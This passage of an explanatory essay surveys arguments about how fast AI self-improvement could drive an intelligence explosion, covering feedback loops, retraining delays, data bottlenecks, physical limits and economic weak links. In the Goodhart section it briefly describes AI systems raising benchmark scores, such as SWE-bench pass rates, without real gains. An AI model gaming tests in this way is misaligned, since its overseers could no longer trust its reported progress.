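Both points seem right, but they apply at different times. Until AI can do every part of AI research, the formula overestimates progress, because extra copies have to wait for people to finish the remaining tasks. Once AI can do all of the research, the formula leaves out an important way to go faster. So it matters a great deal when AI takes over the last research tasks, and r can't be used to predict that date.

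Ord also warns that a runaway gain in efficiency may not produce an AI that is good at everything. Much recent progress has come from training on tasks whose answers a computer can check. He isn't sure that current methods, even with unlimited computing power, would succeed in fields without a clear way to score results.

### The time it takes to go round the loop

The r = 1.25 path reaches infinity because the formula assumes that every small improvement is put to work immediately. Real improvements arrive one generation at a time, and Ord's August 2026 paper shows how much the time each generation takes changes the mathematics.

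Growth can reach infinity on a definite date if each generation takes half as long as the last. For this to happen, generation times must shrink fast enough that their total is finite. If successive generations take a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter and so on, the total time grows without limit. Only a finite number of generations can then finish by any given date, so growth stays finite however large the gain from each one. If generations shorten only slightly faster than this, modest gains can add up to infinity, provided those gains don't shrink too quickly.

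The usual economic equations can't show this difference, because in them any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity on a definite date. Once we include the generation time, faster-than-exponential growth with no such date becomes the normal case. In Ord's example, an ability grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next, then 30%, and so on. It would grow about 310-fold in a year but never reach infinity. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) likewise distinguishes progress that AI can keep accelerating without more people or chips from growth that becomes infinite in finite time, and calls only the latter an intelligence explosion.

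Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a literal infinity, so his correction matters mostly for how growth proceeds before any limit is reached. He thinks generation times will probably reach a minimum. An AI can rewrite its own scaffolding in seconds, but the useful rewrites will soon run out if the underlying model never changes. Designing a better pretraining run takes months. Developing a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique that prints the finest features on today's chips, would take decades.

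If the time between generations stops getting shorter but each generation still improves AI by the same proportion, growth becomes exponential. Ord therefore imagines an explosion in phases. Progress would start at the speed of human research, accelerate as AI takes over the work and shortens the cycle, continue for a while at a steady machine speed, and level off as the remaining improvements run out.

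A floor on how long each generation takes may matter less in practice than in the mathematics. On the r = 1.25 path, with each generation doubling the software's quality and none taking less than a month, the floor would start to matter only at the ninth doubling. That would come after about fifteen and a half months, when the software was already 256 times better than at the start. From then on it would double every month, and a millionfold improvement would arrive after about 27 months instead of 22. The curve would no longer reach infinity in a finite time, but this would make little difference to anyone trying to regulate the technology. Ord agrees that very fast growth could be dangerous even if it never reached infinity. If AI merely made research ten times faster, without changing the shape of the curve, a decade of progress would still happen every year.

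Ord also shows that measurements over a limited period can't prove that an explosion is under way or rule one out, unless we already know the form of the growth equation. An r above 1 is some evidence for an explosion, but he thinks we should also track generation times, and he suggests governments might require frontier companies to report them.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches a related result using a ratio similar to the k in Fermi's reactor. The ratio compares how much an improvement in AI boosts later research with how quickly research is getting harder. If it is above one, the effect of an extra improvement grows from one development cycle to the next, but it can multiply by no more than that ratio each cycle, however much research the company does in between. With a ratio of 1.5 and a six-month cycle, for example, the effect can grow at most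 2.25-fold in a year.

The ratio can also fall below one again as discoveries get harder, which would end the explosion without anyone intervening. Burtsev adds that companies learn from each other, so the industry's ratio could be above one even if every company's own ratio was below it. A company that measured only its own progress might not notice that the industry's ratio was above one.

### Retraining

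The most obvious limit on how fast software can improve is the time it takes to train a new model, which was about three months for a leading system when Eth and Davidson wrote. They argue that developers can use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. If training becomes 30 times more efficient, for instance, a company could cut each run to a third of its length and still train with ten times as much effective computing. Some improvements, such as better prompts and scaffolding, need no retraining.

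Davidson estimates the effect of retraining in Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which he describes as a rough research note. In his central case without retraining, software has to double about five times before the pace of progress doubles, as on the r = 1.25 path. With retraining, it has to double six times, because the company uses one doubling to halve the length of the training run. Progress still accelerates, but the acceleration takes about 20% longer. The delay matters more in extreme cases. If the pace would otherwise double with every doubling of software, it takes two doublings with retraining.

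Davidson's spreadsheet models show a much longer delay from retraining. They start when AI has just taken over all AI research, software is improving about ten times as fast as in 2025, and training the latest model took 100 days. In one typical run, the modelled software level becomes infinite after about 5 months without retraining and 16 months with it. If the first training run takes only 30 days, the 16 months fall to 10. Davidson concludes that an explosion is unlikely to finish in under ten months unless training runs become much shorter beforehand or the improvements that need no retraining are large.

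The two calculations differ because the 20% figure is based on companies gradually shortening their training runs as research speeds up, whereas in the spreadsheet AI takes over the research while the runs are still long. Retraining would therefore slow an explosion most if automation came suddenly. This is mildly reassuring, because people would also have the least time to prepare for a sudden start. All of these figures depend on a company being able to halve the length of a run by halving the computing it uses, and to keep doing so. If some training steps can't be shortened this way, the delay would be longer.

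### Three feedback loops

A software explosion is the fastest of three possible feedback loops that Forethought describes. In the other two, AI designs better chips, and AI and robots build more of them. Forethought measures progress in effective computing, which is raw computing power multiplied by the efficiency of its software. All of its figures are very rough.

| Loop | Work that AI takes over | Main delay | Chance that it accelerates on its own | Room for improvement |
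|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Research at AI companies | About 3 months to train a new model | 50% | A trillionfold |
| Chip technology | Research and design at chip companies | Many months to adapt factories and print new chips | 65% | A millionfold |
| Chip production | Building and running chip factories, including the mining | Years to build a new factory | 80% | About 100,000-fold with energy captured on Earth |

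Forethought expects AI to take over software research first, then chip research, then chip production. Software research happens entirely on computers, and AI companies already have the data and can observe their own staff at work. Chip research depends more on physical experiments and on specialised skills that people learn through apprenticeship, usually outside AI companies. Chip production also needs capable robots, and robotics has improved relatively slowly.

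The slower loops, hardware research and production, look more likely to accelerate. Historically, each doubling of total spending on hardware research has come with about five doublings in the computing power that a dollar buys. Some of that spending went on equipment, so AI labour alone would achieve less, but progress would still accelerate as long as the figure stayed above one, which leaves plenty of room. In production, if robots can build everything needed to make more robots and factories, twice as many robots can build twice as much, which is enough for exponential growth. Any improvement in the robots would then make that growth accelerate. Scarce raw materials could limit it, though in the past innovation has more than made up for scarcity.

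The loops can also work together. Forethought puts the chance of accelerating progress at about 75% if AI automates both software and chip technology, and at about 90% if it automates all three. These estimates leave out war, regulation and other human obstacles, so the overall chances are lower.

A software explosion that stalls would therefore delay a wider explosion without ruling it out. In one of Forethought's scenarios, software quickly improves about a thousandfold and then slows down, and progress speeds up again only when better chips and new factories arrive. In another, software improves at least a millionfold within months, and the resulting AI finds ways to make chips and build factories so quickly that people never notice a pause.

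In a gradual scenario, neither software nor chip design is enough to make progress accelerate. AI keeps improving at about the pace of 2020 to 2024 while robots and factories multiply at an uncertain rate. Their doubling time shrinks to months or less only later. AI far beyond human ability would arrive after a long industrial expansion, and Forethought says that relatively few people have thought through what that would mean.

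## The case that superhuman skill must be learnt by acting in the world

Suppose that a software explosion happens, and one company's data centre holds millions of AIs that are far better than any person at improving AI. Tom Reed, a former GovAI researcher, doubts that they could also cure Alzheimer's disease or run a large company. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed argues that nobody gets good at solving a kind of problem without a supply of such problems, and that the only way to get that supply is through slow, expensive work in the outside world.

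Reed argues that AI gets good at what it practises, but that AI companies don't have the data for it to practise most kinds of work. In his view, neither better learning algorithms nor simulations can make up for the missing data. He concludes that AI will become superintelligent across the board only after people have put it to work throughout the economy. He still thinks the world will almost certainly not look normal in fifty years.

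### Skill and practice

Reed thinks a model's abilities depend on what its training let it practise, which would explain why they are so uneven. His example is AI that outscores Stanford law graduates on the bar exam but can't practise law, and keeps losing at noughts and crosses. He sees no reason for this unevenness to end when AI takes over AI research. People often picture intelligence as a single quantity, and the technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) compares the usual graph of it to a scale of loudness, on which it is easy to imagine AI surpassing us. If that picture were right, an AI that became brilliant at AI research would become brilliant at medicine too.

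He also points to how companies now improve their models. Much of the progress comes from environments, the practice settings that engineers build for reinforcement learning. Mechanize, which sells these environments, says one engineer spends a week building each one to fix a single failure in a leading model. Reed asks whether anyone expects to continue this way all the way to superintelligence. Peter McIntyre, who runs another supplier, says in Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* that the work depends heavily on scarce experts. His company builds environments that train models to resist hidden malicious instructions, and it can hire from only a limited number of top specialists in such attacks.

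Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, draws a similar conclusion from what the companies pay for. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) argues that there would be little point in training a model to use Excel if it could soon learn Excel on the job, as people do. He adds that an AI doesn't need to make a consultant's slides to do AI research. He infers that the companies expect their models to keep generalising poorly. But a company with paying customers has a reason to teach Excel now even if it expects a far better learner in two years, so we can't infer much about its expectations from its spending.

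Reed grants that reinforcement learning might generalise better than he thinks, but he would expect the companies to have demonstrated it by now. The lack of a demonstration is fairly weak evidence, and direct tests of whether trained skills carry over to new work are better.

### Text about a task and a record of doing it

AI companies can find plenty of text about most jobs, but Reed argues that it is the wrong kind. It consists of descriptions, commentary and advice, and leaves out the steps people took when they did the work. Being able to predict every word of a president's biography would not enable a model to win an election. Reed compares current training to teaching a chess program with commentary on chess instead of games.

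Reed suggests asking a language model for advice on Dominion, a popular card game with plenty of strategy guides online. Claude writes persuasively about Dominion but isn't great at it. He thinks this is because its training rewarded advice that looks good rather than strategies that win.

Computer code is the exception, because a program is text. Public code repositories contain the finished work, often with a history of the changes that led to it, so a model that correctly predicts the next line of a program has done part of the programmer's job. Predicting code still doesn't match a programmer's work perfectly, and Reed gives this as the reason companies can't yet simply hire a coding agent as a software engineer.

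Formal mathematics seems to belong with code, although Reed doesn't discuss it. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's AlphaProof started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs written by people, then generated a hundred million more by practising in a system that checks each step. Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, which Understanding AI reported in November 2026, doesn't refute Reed, because proofs, like code, are text that a computer can check.

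To show how unusual code is, Reed asks how good AI would be at programming if the internet had never existed. He guesses that people would have had to spend tens of billions of hours creating the training data, and he thinks most kinds of work today lack ready-made data in the same way.

The natural reply is that AI uses data very inefficiently and could learn from much less. The Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI* estimates that a person hears and reads about 200 million tokens (words or pieces of words) before adulthood. Frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions, at least 50,000 times as many. Making the models bigger wouldn't close the gap, because by Patel's calculation from published scaling laws, even an infinitely large model would still need about a tenth as much data for the same result. But since people learn from so little data, much more efficient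 learning must be possible.

Reed answers that even a thousandfold gain in sample efficiency does not help if there is no relevant data. Forethought credits the AI researcher Herbie Bradley with distinguishing three things a developer might lack: quantity (more examples of a familiar kind), quality (better examples of a familiar skill), and coverage (any examples at all of some skill). A company lacks coverage if, for instance, it has thousands of finished financial spreadsheets but no record of how anyone built them. Greater sample efficiency mainly makes up for missing quantity, whereas Reed's argument is about coverage.

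He is right about the arithmetic, but the same zero applies to people. A new chief executive has no record of how to run this company next year, only books, some experience elsewhere and whatever she learns after starting. Since superintelligence means outperforming the best human experts, an AI would only have to make better use of the same things. Reed thinks AI could already help design drones for Ukraine, but he doubts that a future model could produce a superior drone without advice from the front line or seeing its first prototypes crash. Probably no human engineer could either. The example shows that drone designers need feedback, but not whether an AI would need more of it than they do.

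### Goodhart's law in a data centre

Reed first argues that an isolated AI that invented its own practice tasks would have no reliable way to tell whether it was improving. He relies on Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. For example, if a school pays its teachers according to exam results, the results may rise without pupils learning more.

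Something similar has happened with SWE-bench, a test in which AI systems fix faults in real open-source programs and are graded automatically. According to Reed, the people who maintain those programs would reject almost half of the fixes that pass. If a model passes on 60 tasks out of 100, only a little over 30 of its fixes may be good enough to use. Developers can also raise a model's pass rate without increasing the number of usable fixes.

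Suppose Claude 8 is designing Claude 9 to be better at winning presidential elections. It has only a test meant to measure this skill, so it can keep the changes that raise the score but can't check whether they would win votes. Reed thinks an isolated AI would improve its scores this way and appear to approach superintelligence, but much of the improvement wouldn't carry over outside the laboratory. He calls this a "Goodhart Singularity".

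Silver and Sutton also worry that if experts reward plans before anyone has tried them, an AI can't learn to prefer a better plan whose merits the experts fail to see. They want rewards to come from a plan's consequences. For a cake recipe, the reaction of someone who eats the cake is a better signal than the opinion of an expert who has only read the recipe.

Goodhart's law is a reason for developers to check their scores against reality occasionally, but these checks require far less contact with the world than deploying AI throughout the economy. Asking a few maintainers to review some fixes is enough to reveal the problem with SWE-bench. Such checks are much harder to arrange for elections, or for decisions whose results take ten years to appear.

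### Information that exists only once people act

Reed's other objection to simulation comes from economics. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), Friedrich Hayek argued that central planners could never collect the knowledge an economy depends on, because it consists of local facts scattered among millions of people. He later described competition as a way of discovering facts that nobody would otherwise know. Reed notes that Ludwig von Mises had made the argument about planning earlier.

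Applied to AI, the argument is that some practice data doesn't exist until people act. For example, buyers may not know how they will respond to a new product until they see it on the shelf next to its rivals. Reed suspects that even an arbitrarily intelligent simulator couldn't generate such data. Bradley adds that deploying AI may change the tasks in an economy, which would make earlier data out of date.

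Reed illustrates this with Twilight Imperium, a board game that takes about twelve hours. He spends weeks planning his strategy, but within about five minutes of play the plan has almost no predictive value. He expects much the same to happen to a "superintelligence" that has spent a year improving itself in a data centre.

He calls this part of his case speculative, and it probably proves less than he wants. Good players of Twilight Imperium can't foresee how a game will go either, but they still beat bad ones. Silver and Sutton list poker and Stratego, which both involve hidden information, among the games in which programs have matched or beaten people after learning by playing against themselves. But those programs knew the rules and what counts as winning. Someone launching a product may not know what customers want or what rivals are allowed to do next, so skill at poker is only limited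 evidence about skill in business.

### Patel's broadly deployed explosion

Reed's premises suggest a slow start, but they don't imply that progress will stay slow. In *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, Patel (2025) argues that the main missing ability is continual learning, or improving through experience after training. He imagines a saxophone school in which each pupil makes one attempt, then leaves written notes for the next pupil, who has never played. However good the notes become, no pupil will play well on the first try. He thinks users who refine their instructions to a language model face much the same problem. A model can pick up his preferences during a session, but it loses them when the session ends.

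Another of Patel's examples comes from a biologist who had to decide whether dots on her slides were macrophages, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher told her that a model could easily learn to do this. Patel agrees, but points out that it wouldn't be worth building one training process for the way a single laboratory prepares its slides and another for the next small task, when a human assistant would learn from a few remarks.

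Once AI can learn like this, Patel expects a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion". Copies of one model would do different jobs throughout the economy and pool what they learnt, so a single AI would in effect learn every job at once. A thousand copies that each worked for a month would gain about 83 years of experience between them. Patel thinks such an AI might quickly become superintelligent in practice, even without better algorithms. But a million copies still couldn't find out within a month what a drug does to patients after ten years, because pooling experience doesn't shorten the wait for results.

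Self-driving cars show how slow learning in the world can be. Transformer cites a case study in which the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare the cars' development with that of AlphaZero, AlphaGo Zero's successor. AlphaZero mastered chess in hours by playing itself, but the cars took decades, partly because safety limits how quickly developers can try things on the road. Yet a teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice. Slow feedback delayed the cars so much because they also needed an enormous amount of it. It would delay a learner as efficient as a teenager much less.

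Experts disagree about how hard continual learning will be. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, treats Patel's version as a systems problem that better management of a model's records and context could largely solve. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed with Patel, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought the problem might be easier than it seems. Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher, predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. In August of that year, Patel still described continual learning as a future development.

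In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, Dwarkesh Patel expects companies to release their best models sooner once deployment becomes part of training. Anthropic used its Mythos model internally from February 2026 and released it in June. He argues that with continual learning, that delay would have meant losing four months of experience. He also predicts that leading companies will pull further ahead, because a better model attracts more work to learn from. In December 2025 he had expected no runaway lead, since rivals copy each other and the millionth AI consultant would have little left to learn that the others had missed. The two predictions are in tension, and nobody yet has data on how quickly the benefits of extra deployment would shrink.

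### Could the learner come first?

Reed doubts that an isolated company's automated researchers could choose between learning algorithms without a varied set of real problems to test them on, which evolution had. This would be a problem for the company's obvious plan, which is to have the researchers invent an excellent continual learner and then deploy it. The learner wouldn't need to know everything beforehand, because it could learn each new job within days. Reed quotes Bradley's warning against treating AI companies as "a black box separate from the world".

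Bradley's remark also counts against the thought experiment of a completely isolated data centre. AI companies can practise on their own research, and they have millions of users and enough money to buy more data. Tom Davidson of Forethought answers Reed's doubt by arguing that learning algorithms transfer between fields far better than trained models do, so a modest set of problems might be enough.

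Reed told Transformer that missing data would slow even AI research, because much of that work depends on unwritten skills such as judging which experiments are promising, running huge computing clusters and making the chips. Even if every employee of TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, wore a camera and explained what they were doing, he suspects that developers would need months of recordings to begin with and that their first attempt to use them would fail. He suspects that many small delays like this would stretch a takeoff by several years. In his essay, he acknowledges that AI companies could also build their own factories and record the workers. He recorded a spoken version in August 2026 with almost the same argument.

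A delay of several years would matter a great deal to anyone preparing for superintelligence. But the claim that there would be such a delay is much weaker, and easier to defend, than the claim that an AI could never acquire these skills without being deployed throughout the economy.

### Where the argument comes from

The idea that practical skill can't be put fully into words is much older than language models. Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that we know more than we can tell. In an earlier book he worked out the rule that cyclists follow to stay upright. For a given tilt, the sharpness of the turn should fall with the square of the speed. Hardly any cyclist knows this rule, and learning it wouldn't help anyone to ride.

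The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus used this kind of point against AI in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). The programs of the time followed explicit rules, and Dreyfus argued that human experts don't. He thought experts rely on having a body and being involved in a situation that matters to them. Neural networks have partly vindicated him, since they do better than the old programs and nobody writes their rules. But they also weaken the argument from tacit knowledge, because they can pick up patterns that no one has ever stated. The blog Wyclif's Dust gives the example of someone who gets a feel for an internet forum's culture just by reading it, though it suggests that text probably leaves out much tacit knowledge. It also raises the question of how far such knowledge carries over, even from a town planner's job in Leeds to the same job in Bristol.

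In *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990), the MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that an intelligent system's concepts have to be grounded in the physical world through sensing and acting. He built simple robots that reacted directly to their surroundings, without first making a detailed internal map.

In *Thinkism*, an essay on his blog The Technium, Kelly rejects the belief that a sufficiently intelligent AI could solve problems just by thinking about them, which he named "thinkism". He argues that no intelligence could work out how cells age by reading all the scientific literature, and that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. He surely overstates this, because old data can contain discoveries that nobody has noticed. But he is right that sometimes only an experiment can show which of several possible worlds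 we live in.

Silver and Sutton, leading researchers in reinforcement learning, apply this argument to AI. An AI that had learnt only from human ideas of 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits living in objects, and one that had learnt only from those of 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People had to test each set of ideas against the world to get beyond it. Without such tests, Silver and Sutton say, an AI becomes an "echo chamber of existing human knowledge".

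Their premise is close to Reed's, but they are much more optimistic about speed. They think that present technology is a good enough foundation and that AI will soon learn mainly from experience. This experience includes running code and checking proofs, which can be extremely fast. Reed's delay therefore depends on how much of the necessary experience has to come from slow processes.

### Bodies, practice and unknown facts

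These writers make claims of quite different strength, and the success of language models doesn't affect them all equally.

The boldest claim is that understanding needs a body. Systems trained largely on text now write complex software and prove important theorems, which is strong evidence against this claim, at least for abstract subjects. Patel also points out that people born blind or deaf have the same general intelligence as everyone else, though they still touch things and move around, so they are a weaker test than a language model. A defender of Brooks could say that the models' understanding comes from writers who had bodies. That may well be true, but then an AI could acquire such understanding from text without having a body itself.

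A more modest claim is that skill needs practice on the task. Language models are evidence against a strict version, because they can often follow instructions for a job that nobody has put in exactly that form before. A looser version fits the evidence better, since AI has improved fastest at code and mathematics, where practice is easy and computers can check the results. Reed's argument is much stronger if every disease counts as a separate task, because practice on old drugs may then help very little with a new one. If designing drugs is a single task, that practice should help.

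The claim that some facts can't be known before anyone acts is the hardest to dispute. A model's success with text doesn't count against it, because the text doesn't contain those facts. But the claim is too weak to support Reed's conclusion on its own. Such facts must also be numerous and slow to collect, and AI must need them to outperform people who don't have them either. For example, an AI doctor might not know how a new drug will affect a particular patient's liver. If it chose drugs better than the best human doctors did from the same test results, it would already be superhuman at prescribing, and it would learn the effect on the liver the same way they do.

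## The case that physical processes delay the effects of intelligence

Suppose that an AI already outperforms the best biologists at everything they do by thinking, and that it designs a cancer drug in an afternoon. Laboratory staff still have to grow cells to test the drug on, which can take weeks, and faster thinking doesn't make the cells grow sooner. Animal tests take months, and tests on patients often take years. If the drug works, someone has to build a factory to make it. The tests delay both what the AI can learn and the drug's effects on the world, while building the factory delays only the effects.

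Dario Amodei of Anthropic examines such delays in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He imagines an AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, running as millions of copies that each work ten to a hundred times as fast as a person. It has no body, but it can direct people and operate laboratory equipment. Amodei finds it equally implausible that this "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would transform the world within days and that it would add very little.

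### What limits a fast thinker

In economics, the marginal return to an input is the extra output from adding a bit more of it. An air force that has run out of planes, for example, gains little from more pilots. Amodei proposes treating intelligence as an input too, and asking how much being smarter helps with a given task and how soon. He guesses that five things limit this benefit.

One limit is the speed of the outside world. A more intelligent experimenter can't make cells and animals live faster, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. Another limit is missing data, such as the collider results that Kelly says physicists need. Amodei adds that superintelligent physicists might at least get a bigger accelerator built sooner. Some systems are also too complex or chaotic to predict. For example, even an extremely powerful AI could generally predict the motion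 of three bodies orbiting each other only slightly further ahead than today's computers can.

People also impose limits, because the law requires clinical trials and habits change slowly. Amodei assumes that a well-behaved AI would respect both. The last limit is physics. Nothing travels faster than light, and a chip can hold only so many transistors before it becomes unreliable.

Chaos and physics mostly limit what AI can ever do. The timing of takeoff depends more on slow experiments, missing data and human institutions, which Amodei expects AI to find ways around eventually. For example, AI might develop cell tests that replace animal tests, or help improve the clinical trial system. He therefore expects other factors to hold intelligence back heavily at first and less over time.

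### A century of biology in a decade

Even with these delays, Amodei thinks AI could deliver 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within five to ten years, including the end of most cancer and perhaps a doubling of the human lifespan. In a later essay, which Lockwood quotes in *From The Adolescence of Technology by Dario Amodei*, he says that AI may be only one or two years away from building its next generation by itself.

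Amodei, who has worked in biology and neuroscience, bases the estimate on how biology advances. He thinks the field makes about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, and that these discoveries drive more than half of its progress. He thinks a much larger number of talented researchers could make them at least ten times as often. The same few people tend to make these discoveries, which suggests skill rather than luck, and some discoveries are made long after they become possible. Scientists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise it could edit almost any gene.

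CRISPR shows that at least one great discovery was delayed by the lack of an idea, but not how many others were. Discoveries that had to wait for a better microscope make less memorable stories, so people are less likely to cite them.

Amodei is open to the possibility of 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years, but very sceptical of 100 years in one. These views are consistent, even though 1,000 years in ten averages 100 a year, if each project has a minimum length but any number can run at once. If every new treatment takes four years, however clever its designers are, nothing arrives for the first four years, and then the results of a thousand parallel projects may arrive together. Such a delay is little guide to how much AI will eventually achieve, and someone who watched only for finished treatments would get almost no warning.

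### The arithmetic of waiting

For a single project, a short formula gives the effect of faster thinking. If thinking takes up a fraction p of the project's time, and it becomes s times as fast, then the whole project speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, the parts of a process that don't get faster limit how much faster the whole can get. If a project needs 70 weeks of thinking and 30 weeks of experiments, making the thinking ten times as fast cuts the total from 100 weeks to 37, a speed-up of 2.7. Making it a hundred times as fast cuts the total to 30.7 weeks. Even if thinking took no time, the experiments would still take 30 weeks, so the speed-up can never exceed about 3.3. An AI that thinks ten times as fast as a person therefore provides most of the benefit, saving 63 of the 70 weeks that faster thinking could save.

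The main reply is that p isn't fixed, because better thinking also changes which experiments people run. Suppose the 30 weeks consist of ten three-week experiments run one after another. A better scientist might see that she would learn nothing useful from five of them. If she skipped those and thinking took no time, the project would take 15 weeks, a speed-up of 6.7. If the remaining five don't depend on each other's results, she could run them all at once and finish in three weeks, a speed-up of 33.

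This is a strong reply to anyone who treats 3.3 as a law of nature. The remaining limit is the number of experiments that must be done in sequence, multiplied by the time each takes. But running five experiments at once needs five sets of equipment, and it may be impossible to tell which experiments are useless until somebody has done them. *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a reply on LessWrong, disagrees with Amodei's view that factors other than intelligence will eventually limit AI's effects, because nobody can be confident that most of these bottlenecks have no way round them. That's fair, but it gives no reason to think that AI would find a way round them within months.

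### Weak links in the economy

Economists apply similar reasoning to whole economies. If one input can't easily replace another, output depends mostly on whichever is scarcest. The usual example is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 because a rubber seal, an O-ring, failed in the cold. Improving the other parts would not have saved it.

The Stanford economist Charles Jones, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), points out that the computing power on an ordinary desk is now about 100 million times that of the best computers of the early 1970s. Productivity hasn't risen in proportion, and the American economy has kept growing at about 2% a year. Jones also considers the effect of infinitely abundant software. Software is about 2% of the economy, so under the formula, with p = 0.02 and unlimited s, people would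 be only about 2% richer.

Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026) attributes the benefits of automation mainly to moving tasks from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve quickly. On individual tasks, capital's productivity has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than labour's. But the tasks that people still do limit the gains from automating the others. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) reports Jones and Tonetti's forecasts that output will be about 4% higher by 2040 and that a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100.

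The result depends heavily on how fast automation happens. According to Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Jones's fastest scenario has growth reaching 13% a year by 2040, a rate that would double the economy in under six years. The blog's author expects at least 30%, because he thinks automation will come sooner than Jones is willing to imagine.

*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the arguments, gives the most important reply to the economists, which is that automating the last tasks removes the last bottlenecks. If automated tasks take no time, automating half of the work doubles output, automating 98% raises it fiftyfold, and automating 99% raises it a hundredfold. The step from 98% to 99% doubles output, as the first half did. Growth could therefore look modest for a long time and then become explosive as the last tasks are automated.

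Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, accepts much of this, since he says growth will accelerate only after the vast majority of weak links are gone. The two sides largely agree on the shape of the curve but disagree about when the last tasks will be automated. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) surveys a literature that is similarly divided. In one model, the sectors that are hardest to improve keep growth bounded. In another, runaway growth is possible despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

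The reply works for jobs that people do now and AI could take over later, but it works less well for time spent waiting on a physical process. An AI can replace the technician who looks after a dish of cells, but the cells still need time to grow.

Jones also warns that weak links may delay AI's benefits without delaying its dangers. A chain fails when a single link breaks, so someone who used AI to hack the financial system could do enormous damage long before anyone had automated the other links.

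### Saturating returns

The neuroscientist Konrad Kording thinks that intelligence saturates, meaning that each addition to it helps less than the last. In *Intelligence saturation*, he says that even an infinitely smart brain wouldn't let a baseball player reach every ball, because arms can move only so fast. He and the economist Ioana Marinescu, his wife, turned the idea into a model in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (2025). They divide the economy into physical production, P, and intelligence production, I, which covers everything that people can do remotely. Total output is

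Y = [τP^ρ + (1 − τ)I^ρ]^(1/ρ).

Here τ is the weight of the physical part, and ρ measures how easily one part can replace the other. If ρ is negative, production needs both parts, so adding intelligence while P stays fixed raises output only up to a ceiling. If ρ is between 0 and 1, intelligence can replace physical work, so output has no ceiling.

With ρ = −1 and τ = 0.3, the equation becomes the speed-up formula with p = 0.7. Multiplying intelligence by 100 then multiplies output by 3.26, and multiplying it by 10,000 multiplies output by 3.33. With ρ = 0.5, the same increases multiply output by about 53 and 4,900. The dispute over whether to expect a modest boom or a runaway one is nearly all about the value of ρ.

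Nobody has measured ρ, so Kording and Marinescu borrow a value from studies of how easily machines replace workers in manufacturing, which makes ρ negative. They also have suggestive evidence of saturation. Information technology never added more than about one percentage point to annual growth, even at its height in the 1990s and 2000s. In a 2024 survey, Americans who used generative AI said it saved them 5.4% of their time, or 1.4% averaged over everyone. But these figures describe computers and early chatbots that people added to existing jobs, so they may be a poor guide to AI that can do the whole job.

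The ceiling also rises in proportion to P. Kording and Marinescu treat the physical part as almost stationary compared with AI, because American capital grew by only 3.4% a year from 1987 to 2024, while the price of using AI halves about every six months. A reader of Kording's post objected that intelligence may be most of what robots lack. If so, smarter AI would also increase P, at a rate that depends on how quickly people and machines can build robots and factories.

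### Forty years to rearrange a factory

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to take decades to transform the economy, mainly because people will slow it down, rather than physical processes such as cell growth or construction. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI with electricity. They call it "normal" because they expect it to spread as other powerful technologies have, not because they expect its effects to be small.

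"AI as Normal Technology" separates invention, innovation and adoption. Invention produces new methods, such as language models, innovation turns them into products, and adoption is the decision to use them. Each stage has its own limits on speed, so a sudden improvement in models may not lead to a comparable change in how people use them.

Narayanan describes four stages by which AI changes an industry in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a July keynote to machine learning researchers. In the first three stages, as they apply to software, models improve, companies build coding agents from them, and engineers learn to use the agents. The fourth stage is adaptation, when an industry reorganises itself. For instance, many firms might write their own programs instead of buying them from software companies. He thinks adaptation takes decades and has hardly begun, even in software.

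His evidence is how factories adopted electricity. A steam-powered factory had one huge engine, which drove every machine through shafts and belts. Owners gained little when they only replaced that engine with an electric one. They took about 40 years to work out that electricity could deliver power anywhere on the floor, which let them rearrange the factory around the assembly line. They also had to train and hire workers differently, under new labour laws.

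Narayanan thinks unreliability will slow adoption too. If an agent that succeeds at 70% of tasks always succeeds at the same 70%, a company can safely give it those tasks. If it instead fails unpredictably at any task 30% of the time, it is almost useless without supervision. His team tested models from three leading companies, released over about two years, and found that accuracy rose sharply while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

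He also estimates that writing and debugging code was only about a third of a software engineer's work. The rest is deciding what to build and taking responsibility for the result. If AI sped up only the coding, the formula would limit the overall speedup to 1.5 times. But most of the remaining work is also thinking, which AI may come to do, so this limit is much less firm than the one cells impose.

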